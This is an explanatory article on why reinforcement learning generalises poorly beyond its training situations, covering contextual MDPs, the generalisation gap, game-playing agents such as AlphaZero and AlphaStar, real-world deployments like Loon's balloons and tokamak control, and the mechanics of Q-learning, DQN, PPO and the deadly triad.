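# Why reinforcement learning generalises poorly beyond the situations it was trained in

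## What does it mean for a learned behaviour to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial, error and reward. The program tries actions without being shown the right one, receives a score for the result, and over thousands or millions of attempts shifts towards whatever scored higher. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, control robots and, more recently, train language models beyond what they learn from text. Its best-known weakness is that the resulting behaviour often breaks when the situation changes. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail catastrophically on the eleventh, while people adapt to a new level without effort.

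How surprising that is depends on what one expected of the agent, and "generalise" can refer to several different expectations. We can distinguish them with a little notation.

### The agent and its environment

The learner is called the agent, and everything outside its control is called the environment. At time step $t$, the agent observes the state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. For a program learning to get out of a maze, the state could be its position, the actions could be moves in four directions, and the reward could be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

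The agent picks its actions using a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training it means adjusting its weights.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that depend only on the current state and action. Often the agent sees less than the full state, for example only a camera image or the few maze cells around it. The model then becomes a partially observable MDP, and the agent needs some memory of what it saw earlier.

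What the agent tries to make large is the return, the total reward it collects from a given moment on. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the quantity that training maximises is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the exit on its fifth step has a return of $0.9^4$, about 0.66. If it reaches the exit on its tenth step, the return is $0.9^9$, about 0.39. The reward at the exit is 1 either way, so only the discount makes the shorter route better.

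The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. Similarly, $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Many algorithms learn estimates of these values and derive the policy from them.

All these expectations average over outcomes in a single MDP. Moving the walls changes the transition probabilities and so puts the agent in a different MDP, for which the formula above has no term.

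### New states and new environments

For most of the field's history, generalising meant handling new states of the same environment. A large task has far more states than any agent can visit, so the agent can't learn a separate table entry for each one. Instead, it uses a function with fewer parameters than there are states, so adjusting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. An agent that enters an unvisited part of a familiar maze and still heads for the exit has generalised in this sense.

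In a different maze, the agent has the same actions and the same goal, but a step north that used to succeed now runs into a wall. An agent that has learned a route can score the same in the original maze as one that has learned how to find its way through mazes. The failures that Cobbe and colleagues describe occur in new environments.

To reason about "a different maze" one needs a way to write down the whole family of mazes. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied one. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location and device, none of which changes during a visit. They call such a fixed background variable the context, $c$, and define a contextual MDP as a set of contexts, a shared set of states and actions, and a function that assigns an ordinary MDP to every context:

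$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \left(S, A, P^c, R^c, \mu^c\right)$$

Here $P^c$, $R^c$ and $\mu^c$ are the transition probabilities, the reward function and the distribution of starting states under context $c$. The context can be the random seed that determines the layout in a maze generator, or a friction coefficient in a physics simulator. Each value of the context specifies one level.

The context may be visible to the learner or hidden from it. Hallak and colleagues compare a learner that cannot see the context with an agent that knows it and follows the best policy for it from the start of every episode. The learner loses some reward in each new episode until it identifies the context, so its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however well it has learned the individual MDPs.

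Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the current vocabulary on this model. They add a probability distribution over contexts and split the contexts into a training set and a test set. The agent gets a fixed budget of experience on the training contexts. The test then measures its expected return on the test contexts with no further training, which is what "zero-shot" means. A policy with memory may still adjust within a single episode, for instance by noticing that the floor is slippery, but it may not carry anything over to the next one. (Agents that go on learning after deployment are a separate topic, though as the survey points out, even those have to be reasonably good on arrival.)

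The survey then distinguishes three settings, according to how the training and test contexts relate:

- One fixed environment, in which the agent both trains and takes its test. Work on Atari games has mostly had this form.
- New levels from the same distribution. One generator with the same settings produces both sets of levels, and the agent has simply not met most of the test levels before. Procgen, a suite of small video games with randomly generated levels, works this way.
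- Levels from a different distribution, or "out-of-distribution" for short. A policy that learned in a simulator and then has to drive a physical robot is the classic case.

A bad test score has a different cause in each of these settings. If the test levels come from the training distribution, the agent has overfitted to peculiarities of the levels it trained on, and training on more levels of the same sort should help. If the distribution has changed, the agent may have learned everything it could from the training levels and still fail, because nothing in training determined what it should do in the new situation. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and calls the two problems overfitting and domain shift.

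This framing is still in use. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines one distribution of contexts for training and another for evaluation. Contexts can differ in gravity or friction, for example, but the reward function stays the same. *Before We Adapt* (October 2026) still describes most work on the problem as using a contextual MDP and testing on unseen contexts.

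### How far from the training levels?

"Out-of-distribution" is a broad label. Some new levels are much further from the training levels than others, and a maze shows how.

Cobbe and colleagues ran one of their experiments on random mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells. A simpler imaginary version varies only the size of the maze and how slippery the floor is, meaning how often a step goes astray. Training uses dry mazes of every size from 5×5 to 15×15, plus slippery mazes at 5×5 only, where up to 30% of steps go astray.

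A new 9×9 layout with a dry floor is then a case of interpolation, because the agent has trained on many similar mazes, both smaller and larger. A 25×25 maze is extrapolation, and so is a floor on which half of all steps go astray, since each lies beyond anything in training. A 9×9 maze in which 10% of steps go astray falls in between. The agent has trained on that size and on that slipperiness, but never on both together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, shortened here to "recombination". It is harder than it looks, because the agent has met slippery floors only in tiny mazes and has had no chance to learn that size and slipperiness can vary independently.

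The survey also defines recombination geometrically, as the part of the convex hull of the training contexts (the area inside a rubber band stretched around them) that training left out. Its own example doesn't fit this definition. The agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction is 1. The survey counts a test with both at 0.5 as recombination, although that point lies outside the convex hull. The looser reading that the example implies, in which each value is familiar and only the pairing is new, seems more useful.

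Some features of an environment have no natural order. If an agent trains with red, blue and green walls, yellow is neither between those colours nor beyond them. Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered scale as the easiest test, followed by new combinations involving unordered features, then extrapolation along an ordered scale, and finally extrapolation to entirely new unordered values. They argue from principle, rather than from measurements, that standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to extrapolate at all, since there is no reason to expect a policy to respond correctly to values it has never seen. They allow that an agent may still extrapolate if it brings knowledge from elsewhere, has useful assumptions built into its design, or adapts when it meets the new values.

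Many test environments don't let researchers control individual features of a level. When a single random seed decides size, layout and everything else, an experimenter can vary only the number of training levels. Such a test can detect an agent that has memorised its levels, but it can't easily separate failures of recombination from failures of extrapolation. The survey therefore recommends environments that combine random generation with controls the researcher can set.

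How well a behaviour generalises also depends on what the test situations share with the training ones. If the exit was in the top right corner of every training maze, a learned habit of heading there helps in test mazes that follow the same pattern but hurts in mazes with the exit at the bottom left. Kirk and colleagues argue that "better generalisation" is underspecified without assumptions about what training and test levels share, and that an improvement in one setting could do harm in another.

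### The generalisation gap

The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen ones:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

Here $\mathbf{R}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, averaged over the contexts in the training set $C_{\text{train}}$ or the test set $C_{\text{test}}$. The following example uses invented scores to illustrate the formula.

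| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Agent B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Random agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Agent A scores 3.5 points lower on new levels than on its training levels. The random agent's score doesn't drop, because it learned nothing in training, so ranking the three agents by this gap alone would put it first. Anyone reporting the gap should therefore also report the test score.

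Agent A does better than agent B on unseen levels, but Kirk and colleagues note that one might still prefer B for a new setting, because its performance there is less likely to differ greatly from what its training performance suggests. They advise looking at the test score first and using the gap between training and test scores as a supplement, to break ties or when assurance matters more than average performance. This seems right, though the case for B is strongest when nobody can measure performance in the setting that matters, which happens often.

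The gap is harder to interpret out of distribution. Suppose an agent trains on small mazes and is tested on large ones. Large mazes take more steps, so with discounting even a perfect player earns a lower return on them. Part of the gap therefore comes from the longer routes and would remain even if the agent had generalised perfectly. If the test levels are instead easier than the training levels, a gap of zero can hide a real loss of skill.

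For a long time, researchers normally tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on, which makes the generalisation gap zero by definition, whatever the agents have learned.

### Why researchers tested on the training environment

In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, researchers set some of the examples aside and test the model only on those. A model that has merely memorised its training examples does poorly on this test. Reinforcement learning researchers did not adopt this practice, for understandable reasons.

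*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) explains why there seemed to be little need to hold back data for testing in reinforcement learning. Supervised learning uses a fixed data set, so memorising it is the obvious danger. A reinforcement learning agent's actions influence what data it sees, and it usually learns in a simulator that produces unlimited fresh data, so it has no fixed sample to memorise.

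Whiteson and colleagues argued that a designer with unlimited access to the simulator can tailor an algorithm to that one environment by trying different learning rates, starting values and descriptions of the state. At the extreme, an "algorithm" for the Mountain Car benchmark could contain the optimal policy from the start and outscore every competitor that actually learns. They proposed sampling the test environments from a distribution instead, as in a helicopter-hovering task where the wind differs from trial to trial and the agent doesn't know it in advance. For competitions, they suggested also keeping the distribution secret from the designers.

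They define overfitting as tailoring an algorithm to the test at the expense of the range of environments it is meant for. Tailoring it to that range is fitting, which is always desirable. By this standard, a team that wants a controller for only one particular machine does nothing wrong by testing on that machine, but it would be a mistake to treat the score as evidence about other machines.

They were concerned about algorithms that suit one environment too well. Seven years later, Cobbe and colleagues had the same concern about trained policies, and wrote that the most common benchmarks still used the same environments for training and testing. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes evaluating agents by their training return as standard practice in simulated control tasks as well. This practice also affected which methods people used. Cobbe and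 colleagues found that regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from memorising, were used less often in deep reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. They presumed this was because the techniques bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

Separate test levels have since become common in research on generalisation, but testing agents on their training levels is still common enough that textbooks warn against it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a section on overfitting to one scenario or simulator seed, and advises separate distributions for training, validation and final testing. For an agent that manages a communications network, this means holding out whole scenarios, such as link failures or days of heavy load, as well as random seeds.

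## Why did reinforcement learning succeed first in games?

Testing an agent in the environment it trained in shows little about whether it generalises, but it is the right test for chess, because a championship match uses the same board, pieces and rules as every practice game. The agent doesn't need to be able to do anything else. Games have other properties that suit reinforcement learning just as well, and most kinds of work have few of them.

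### What a game supplies

AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind, had nearly all of these advantages. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). They gave it perfect knowledge of the rules but no human games to learn from.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of how the game will end, $v$, where a loss counts as −1 and a win as +1. Before each move in training, the program uses the rules to look ahead along 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. How often it explored each move then gives a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game is over, the rules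 determine the result, $z$, and training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Nobody has to label positions or moves as good, because the rules determine the result and the search provides the target probabilities. The search is possible only because the program can work out exactly where each move leads.

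The rules therefore serve as a fast, exact simulator: looking ahead for one chess move took 40 milliseconds. The program can simply reset the board after each game. Terrible moves do no damage, so the agent can try any number of them. The winner of each game is also beyond dispute.

Video games fit these conditions a little less well. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. One match involves about 20,000 decisions, so the final result gives very little information about which of them were good. The developers used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for events along the way, such as collecting resources. They could still check these rewards against an indisputable measure, whether the agent won.

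The rules of Dota 2 also change, because its publisher keeps releasing new versions. OpenAI moved the agent to a new version eight days before the match with the champions. The team adapted the network to each new version, a procedure they called "surgery", and continued training it, rather than relying on the agent to cope with the changes unaided.

DeepMind had a similar problem with AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. A few weeks before the final evaluation, the publisher changed the set of maps in use. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that they did not retrain the agent but had it play only on the four maps, out of seven, that remained from the old set. This was fair to the human opponents, who can also choose their maps as long as they pick at least four. But AlphaStar's rank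 is no evidence of how it would have played on the three new maps. In both projects, the developers could match the test to the training, which is seldom possible outside games.

### Thousands of years of practice

These agents needed a huge amount of experience, though the published figures use different units and so can't be ranked.

| Agent | Experience in training | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours |
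| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours |
| AlphaStar, first version | up to 200 years of play per agent | 14 days |
| AlphaStar, final version | 16,000 matches at a time per agent | 44 days |
| OpenAI Five | about 2 million frames every 2 seconds | 180 days, spread over 10 months |

Playing 44 million games of chess at an hour each would take a person about 5,000 years without sleep. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the figure for the first AlphaStar, which is equivalent to playing roughly 5,000 times as fast as one person could. That version had learned to play only one of StarCraft's three races, against opponents of the same race, on a single map.

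Most of this volume comes from running many copies of the game at once. OpenAI ran its Dota 2 games at about half normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games. Because a game is software, anyone with the money can run another ten thousand copies, which nobody can do with a power station.

These agents did generalise to new states of the same environment, rather than simply memorising their games. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about $10^{47}$. At 80 moves a game, AlphaZero's 44 million training games contained about 3.5 billion positions, a tiny fraction of that total. To play well, AlphaZero had to evaluate positions it had never met.

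AlphaZero mastered three games with one design, but nothing it learned about chess helped it with shogi, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights every time. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, which is true only of the learning algorithm.

### Opponents that improve with the player

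In self-play, an agent trains by playing against itself, so its opponent gets better whenever the agent does, and the games stay close enough for the results to be informative. A beginner who only played grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better than others, and one who only played other beginners would stop improving. AlphaZero used its latest network for both sides throughout training, so its developers never had to find it a suitable opponent.

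Self-play can also cycle between strategies without making progress. In a game structured like rock-paper-scissors, an agent may learn strategy B to beat A, then C to beat B, and then return to A, which beats C. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play made AlphaStar agents more likely to forget how to beat their earlier opponents, and they built a league of agents to prevent this.

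The league had three main agents, one for each race, and nine "exploiters" whose purpose was to find weaknesses in the others. It regularly saved frozen copies of them all as further opponents, almost 900 in total. A main agent $A$ played about half its games against these past players, and met a given player $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\left(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\right)^p$$

where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With $p = 2$, for example, the agent meets an opponent that it beats half the time 25 times as often as one that it beats in nine games out of ten. An opponent that it always beats never comes up.

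The league was not enough by itself. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile. Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8%. The developers describe the human data as critical, so AlphaStar did not succeed through trial and error alone.

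OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent against copies of itself, then opened it to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could exploit it. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, it still won about 99%. This is good evidence that it could handle unfamiliar opponents. However, the game was the same as in training, and it was a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 characters normally available.

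Self-play varies the opponent's behaviour but not the rules of the game. It also requires a contest with at least two sides and rules that a computer can simulate. A controller for a cooling plant can't train this way because it has no opponent, and there may be no simulator of the plant either.

### What most work lacks

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down what goes wrong when engineers take the method out of simulation. The three researchers worked at Google Brain and DeepMind, and had in mind systems ranging from thermostats and drones to data centres and online recommendations. They list nine difficulties:

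- Learning from records. The agent often has to start from logs of how people or an older controller ran the system, and its developers must estimate how well it will do before they let it act.
- Few trials. Real systems are slow, fragile or expensive. In drug therapy or advertising, the result of a decision may take months to appear.
- Many inputs and possible actions. A recommender system chooses from an enormous catalogue, and a data centre's cooling has a large number of sensors and controls.
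- Safety limits. The agent must respect limits on temperature or force even while it is learning. Violations are rare in the logs, so it has few examples to learn from.
- Hidden and changing conditions. No sensor measures the wear in a robot's joints or the mood of a website's visitor, and a pump gradually loses efficiency.
- Unclear goals. Owners often discover what else they care about only after the agent has improved one measure at the expense of another. They may also need good results for every user, rather than on average.
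- Explanations. The people responsible for a system want to know what a controller is trying to do, and why it failed when it did.
- Speed. The agent has to respond at the system's own pace, and nobody can run the system faster to collect more data.
- Delays. A brake takes time to act, and a recommendation may prove its worth only weeks later.

A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), turned the list of difficulties into simulated control tasks so that researchers could measure how much each one worsens the performance of existing algorithms.

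Some games share several of the listed difficulties with real work. StarCraft II offers about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, hides much of what the opponent is doing and requires decisions in real time. In Dota 2, the agent receives about 16,000 numbers at each step. Reinforcement learning handled all this once it had enough experience, so complexity alone can't explain why games came first. It seems more important that trials in a game are easy to run, mistakes are harmless and everyone agrees on the score.

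A good simulator would also remove some of the other difficulties, since an agent can break a simulated robot repeatedly without damaging a real one. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that good simulators are rarely available. Some systems, such as a cooling plant or a robot handling soft objects, are too complex to model properly. Others vary too much. For example, a robot arm that has to assemble arbitrary objects would need a separate model for each one.

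The list also includes problems other than generalisation. An agent must generalise to cope with a worn joint or a new kind of user, but even one that generalised perfectly would still need someone to tell it what its owner wants.

### Balloons and plasmas

Reinforcement learning has also succeeded outside games, though in problems that have a lot in common with them.

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer them. Such a balloon can only go up or down, so it has to find a height where the wind blows in a useful direction. The task was to stay within 50 km of a chosen point. This is hard because the balloon can measure the wind only where it is and where it has just been, and weather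 forecasts are sometimes wrong.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon trained a new controller for its balloons and tested it against an older one. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped to build the older controller. The new one learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours, at a time when Loon's real balloons had flown about one million in total. In July 2019 it flew over Peru near a balloon with the older controller and stayed closer to its target throughout. In a later test over the Pacific, which lasted 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, it stayed in range more often and used less power, although the older controller was known to do very well at that location. Loon then put the new controller into regular service. This is a company's account of its own product, but the comparison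 was demanding and the result went beyond a single demonstration.

Loon's engineers had to create the conditions that a chess program gets for free. Their simulator gave the agent cheap trials, free restarts and harmless crashes, and distance from the target made a clear score. The simulated winds were not exact, so the team added random noise to historical weather data to expose the agent to a wider range of conditions, as Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) reported. For real flights they wrapped the network in a separate safety layer. What they could not recreate was a test identical to the training, since the real winds were new every day and nobody could reset a balloon that might stay up for months. The controller coped with this, so here reinforcement learning did generalise from a simulator to the world. (Loon closed in 2021, so this is no longer a working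 deployment.)

The next well-known case was in nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a very hot gas, or plasma, away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to command all the control coils of a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network learned only in a simulator and then ran on the real machine. It held plasmas in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

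The plasma team had more favourable game-like conditions than Loon in one respect, because the laws of physics don't change, whereas Dota 2 is updated. Specialists had turned those laws into a simulator that was accurate enough to be useful and required little enough computation to be used for training. The score measured how closely the plasma matched a target the researchers had set in advance. Holding a chosen shape on one particular machine is a much narrower task than running any tokamak, so the result demonstrates very precise control more than breadth.

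Simulators like these take years of expertise to build, and some processes have no good simulator. An alternative is to learn the simulator too. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) took this approach on the same tokamak for the rampdown, the phase in which operators bring a plasma to a controlled end, and tested its predictions in experiments on the machine. This was research rather than routine operation, and it is more relevant to how simulators can be obtained than to how far a policy can generalise.

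As of 2026, the largest use of reinforcement learning outside games is probably training language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. As with games, developers chose tasks that a computer can score and that are easy to repeat.

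## What did deep neural networks change in reinforcement learning?

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and Loon's balloon controller all stored what they had learned in the weights of a neural network. In a small environment, reinforcement learning can use a plain table instead.

### Learning with a table

The best-known method of this kind is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every combination of a state and an action. This number estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the program adjusts the entry for the action it has just taken:

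$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the state the agent ended up in, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, or how far the old estimate was from the target.

Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit, every entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. When the agent first steps from the last square to the exit, the entry for that step rises to 0.5. In the next episode, the step onto the last square gives no reward, but its entry rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5$, or 0.225, because the best entry in the last square is now 0.5. The estimates spread backwards from the exit until the agent can reach it by choosing the highest entry in each square. If the agent keeps trying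 every action in every state, and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the entries converge on the correct values.

A video game is too big for this. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent the last four frames of a game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. With 256 possible grey levels per pixel, the number of possible inputs is

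$$256^{84 \times 84 \times 4} = 256^{28{,}224}$$

which has about 68,000 digits. Most of these inputs are noise that no game ever displays, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but a game can still display far too many screens for an agent to visit them one by one.

Even unlimited storage would not help much, because the table has a separate entry for every screen. If a ball moves by one pixel, the agent has to learn about the new screen from scratch, however often it has seen the ball right next to that spot.

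### One update, many states

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, $Q(s,a;\theta)$, whose weights $\theta$ all states share. The program now adjusts the weights instead of a single entry:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The temporal-difference error, $\delta$, is the same bracket as before, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise this estimate. Moving them also changes the estimate for any other state $\tilde{s}$, by approximately

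$$\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(\tilde{s},a;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

This product is zero for every other state in a table, but in a neural network it tends to be large for inputs that the network processes similarly. This is useful if similar inputs need similar actions, since experience with a ball at one height improves the estimates for nearby heights. But if the network processes two states similarly when they need different actions, learning about one makes the estimate for the other worse.

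TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, showed how well function approximation could work. Its network took 198 numbers describing the board, passed them through a single layer of 40 to 80 units, and estimated the chance of winning. After every move, the program shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, or towards the actual result if the game had ended. After about 300,000 games against itself, a version with almost no built-in knowledge of backgammon played about as well as the best earlier programs, which relied heavily on such knowledge. Later versions, with backgammon-specific inputs that Tesauro added, played nearly as well as the best humans. Mnih and colleagues call TD-Gammon's play superhuman, which seems generous, since it narrowly lost a 100-game series to the world champion in 1998.

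Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Some suggested that the dice helped by leading players into a wide range of positions without deliberate exploration. Researchers had also found that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning its estimates grow without limit. Most of the field therefore preferred linear formulas, which multiply each feature of the state by a weight and add up the results. These have better guarantees, but someone has to work out the right features for each new task.

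### The deep Q-network

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned its own features from the screen. It takes four frames at once because a still image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Its first layers are convolutional, which means they apply small filters that respond to local patterns in the image. The last layer has one output for each joystick action, so the network estimates the value of every action in a single pass.

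Training reduces the average squared temporal-difference error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The formula differs from ordinary Q-learning in two ways, $D$ and $\theta^-$, and each deals with a particular problem.

$D$ is the replay memory. In the 2013 version, it held the most recent million frames, and each training step used 32 transitions chosen from it at random. Consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, so learning from them in order is inefficient. Random selection breaks up these runs, and storing the transitions lets the program use each one several times. Replay also weakens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If moving left currently seems best, most new data come from the left of the screen. If the estimates then change to favour moving right, the new data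 suddenly come mostly from the right. The replay memory makes this shift more gradual because it holds data from many past versions of the policy.

$\theta^-$ stands for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the network that DeepMind added in the 2015 version of DQN. The target includes an estimate of the next state's value. If the current network made that estimate, every update to its weights would also move the target. DQN uses the older copy instead and replaces it only occasionally, which keeps the target still between replacements.

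The table shows average scores from the 2013 paper. The human scores are an expert player's median results after about two hours of practice on each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
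| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat a human expert on three games but reached only about a tenth of the expert's score on Q\*bert and 6% on Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results to these games needing a strategy that extends over long stretches of time.

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes the larger test that followed, on 49 games. DQN outscored earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so the ball would bounce around behind the wall. Performance fell severely when the developers switched off the replay memory.

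The developers used the same network design and settings for all 49 games. This was an advance because earlier systems needed features designed for each task. But as with AlphaZero, they trained a separate network for each game, and it could play only that game.

### Learning the policy directly

Q-learning derives its policy from the values by picking the action with the highest estimate. That is easy with a joystick that has 18 settings, but harder with a robot's motor, which can apply any force within a range. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself, using an estimate of how the expected return changes with the weights:

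$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The advantage, $\hat{A}$, is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many of these methods also train a value function to estimate the advantage. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic.

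The formula is an average over the current policy's own behaviour, so experience from older policies soon becomes unusable. Large updates are risky too, since a policy that suddenly gets worse also collects worse data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, lets the program learn from each batch of experience several times while discouraging the policy from moving too far. It maximises

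$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\rho$ compares an action's new probability with its probability when the agent collected the data. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy chose a successful action 10% of the time. Raising this to 12% improves the objective, but going further brings no extra gain until the agent has collected new data. For an action that turned out badly, the incentive to make it rarer stops at 8%.

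OpenAI used PPO to train its Dota 2 agent. PPO constantly needs fresh experience, which is one reason agents in such projects play so many games, and one reason the method is much easier to use with a fast simulator than with a physical machine.

### How shared estimates can run away

Q-learning and TD-Gammon both learn an estimate partly from another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. DQN also learns off-policy, meaning its data come from a different policy than the one it is learning about. Some of its replay memory comes from older policies, and some of its actions are random so that it explores. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad because it can make the estimates diverge.

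*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard example from earlier work by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. The example has only two states and a single weight, $w$. The estimated value of the first state is $w$ and that of the second is $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero. The true value of both states is therefore 0, and the estimates would be exactly right if $w$ were 0.

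Now suppose the program updates only the first state. Its target is the reward, 0, plus the discounted estimate for the second state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0 + 0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

The target, $1.8w$, is higher than the estimate, $w$, so the program raises $w$. But this raises the second state's estimate twice as much, and the target moves further away.

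| Updates | First state's estimate | Second state's estimate | True value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 0 |
| 50 | 46.9 | 93.8 | 0 |
| 100 | about 2,200 | about 4,400 | 0 |

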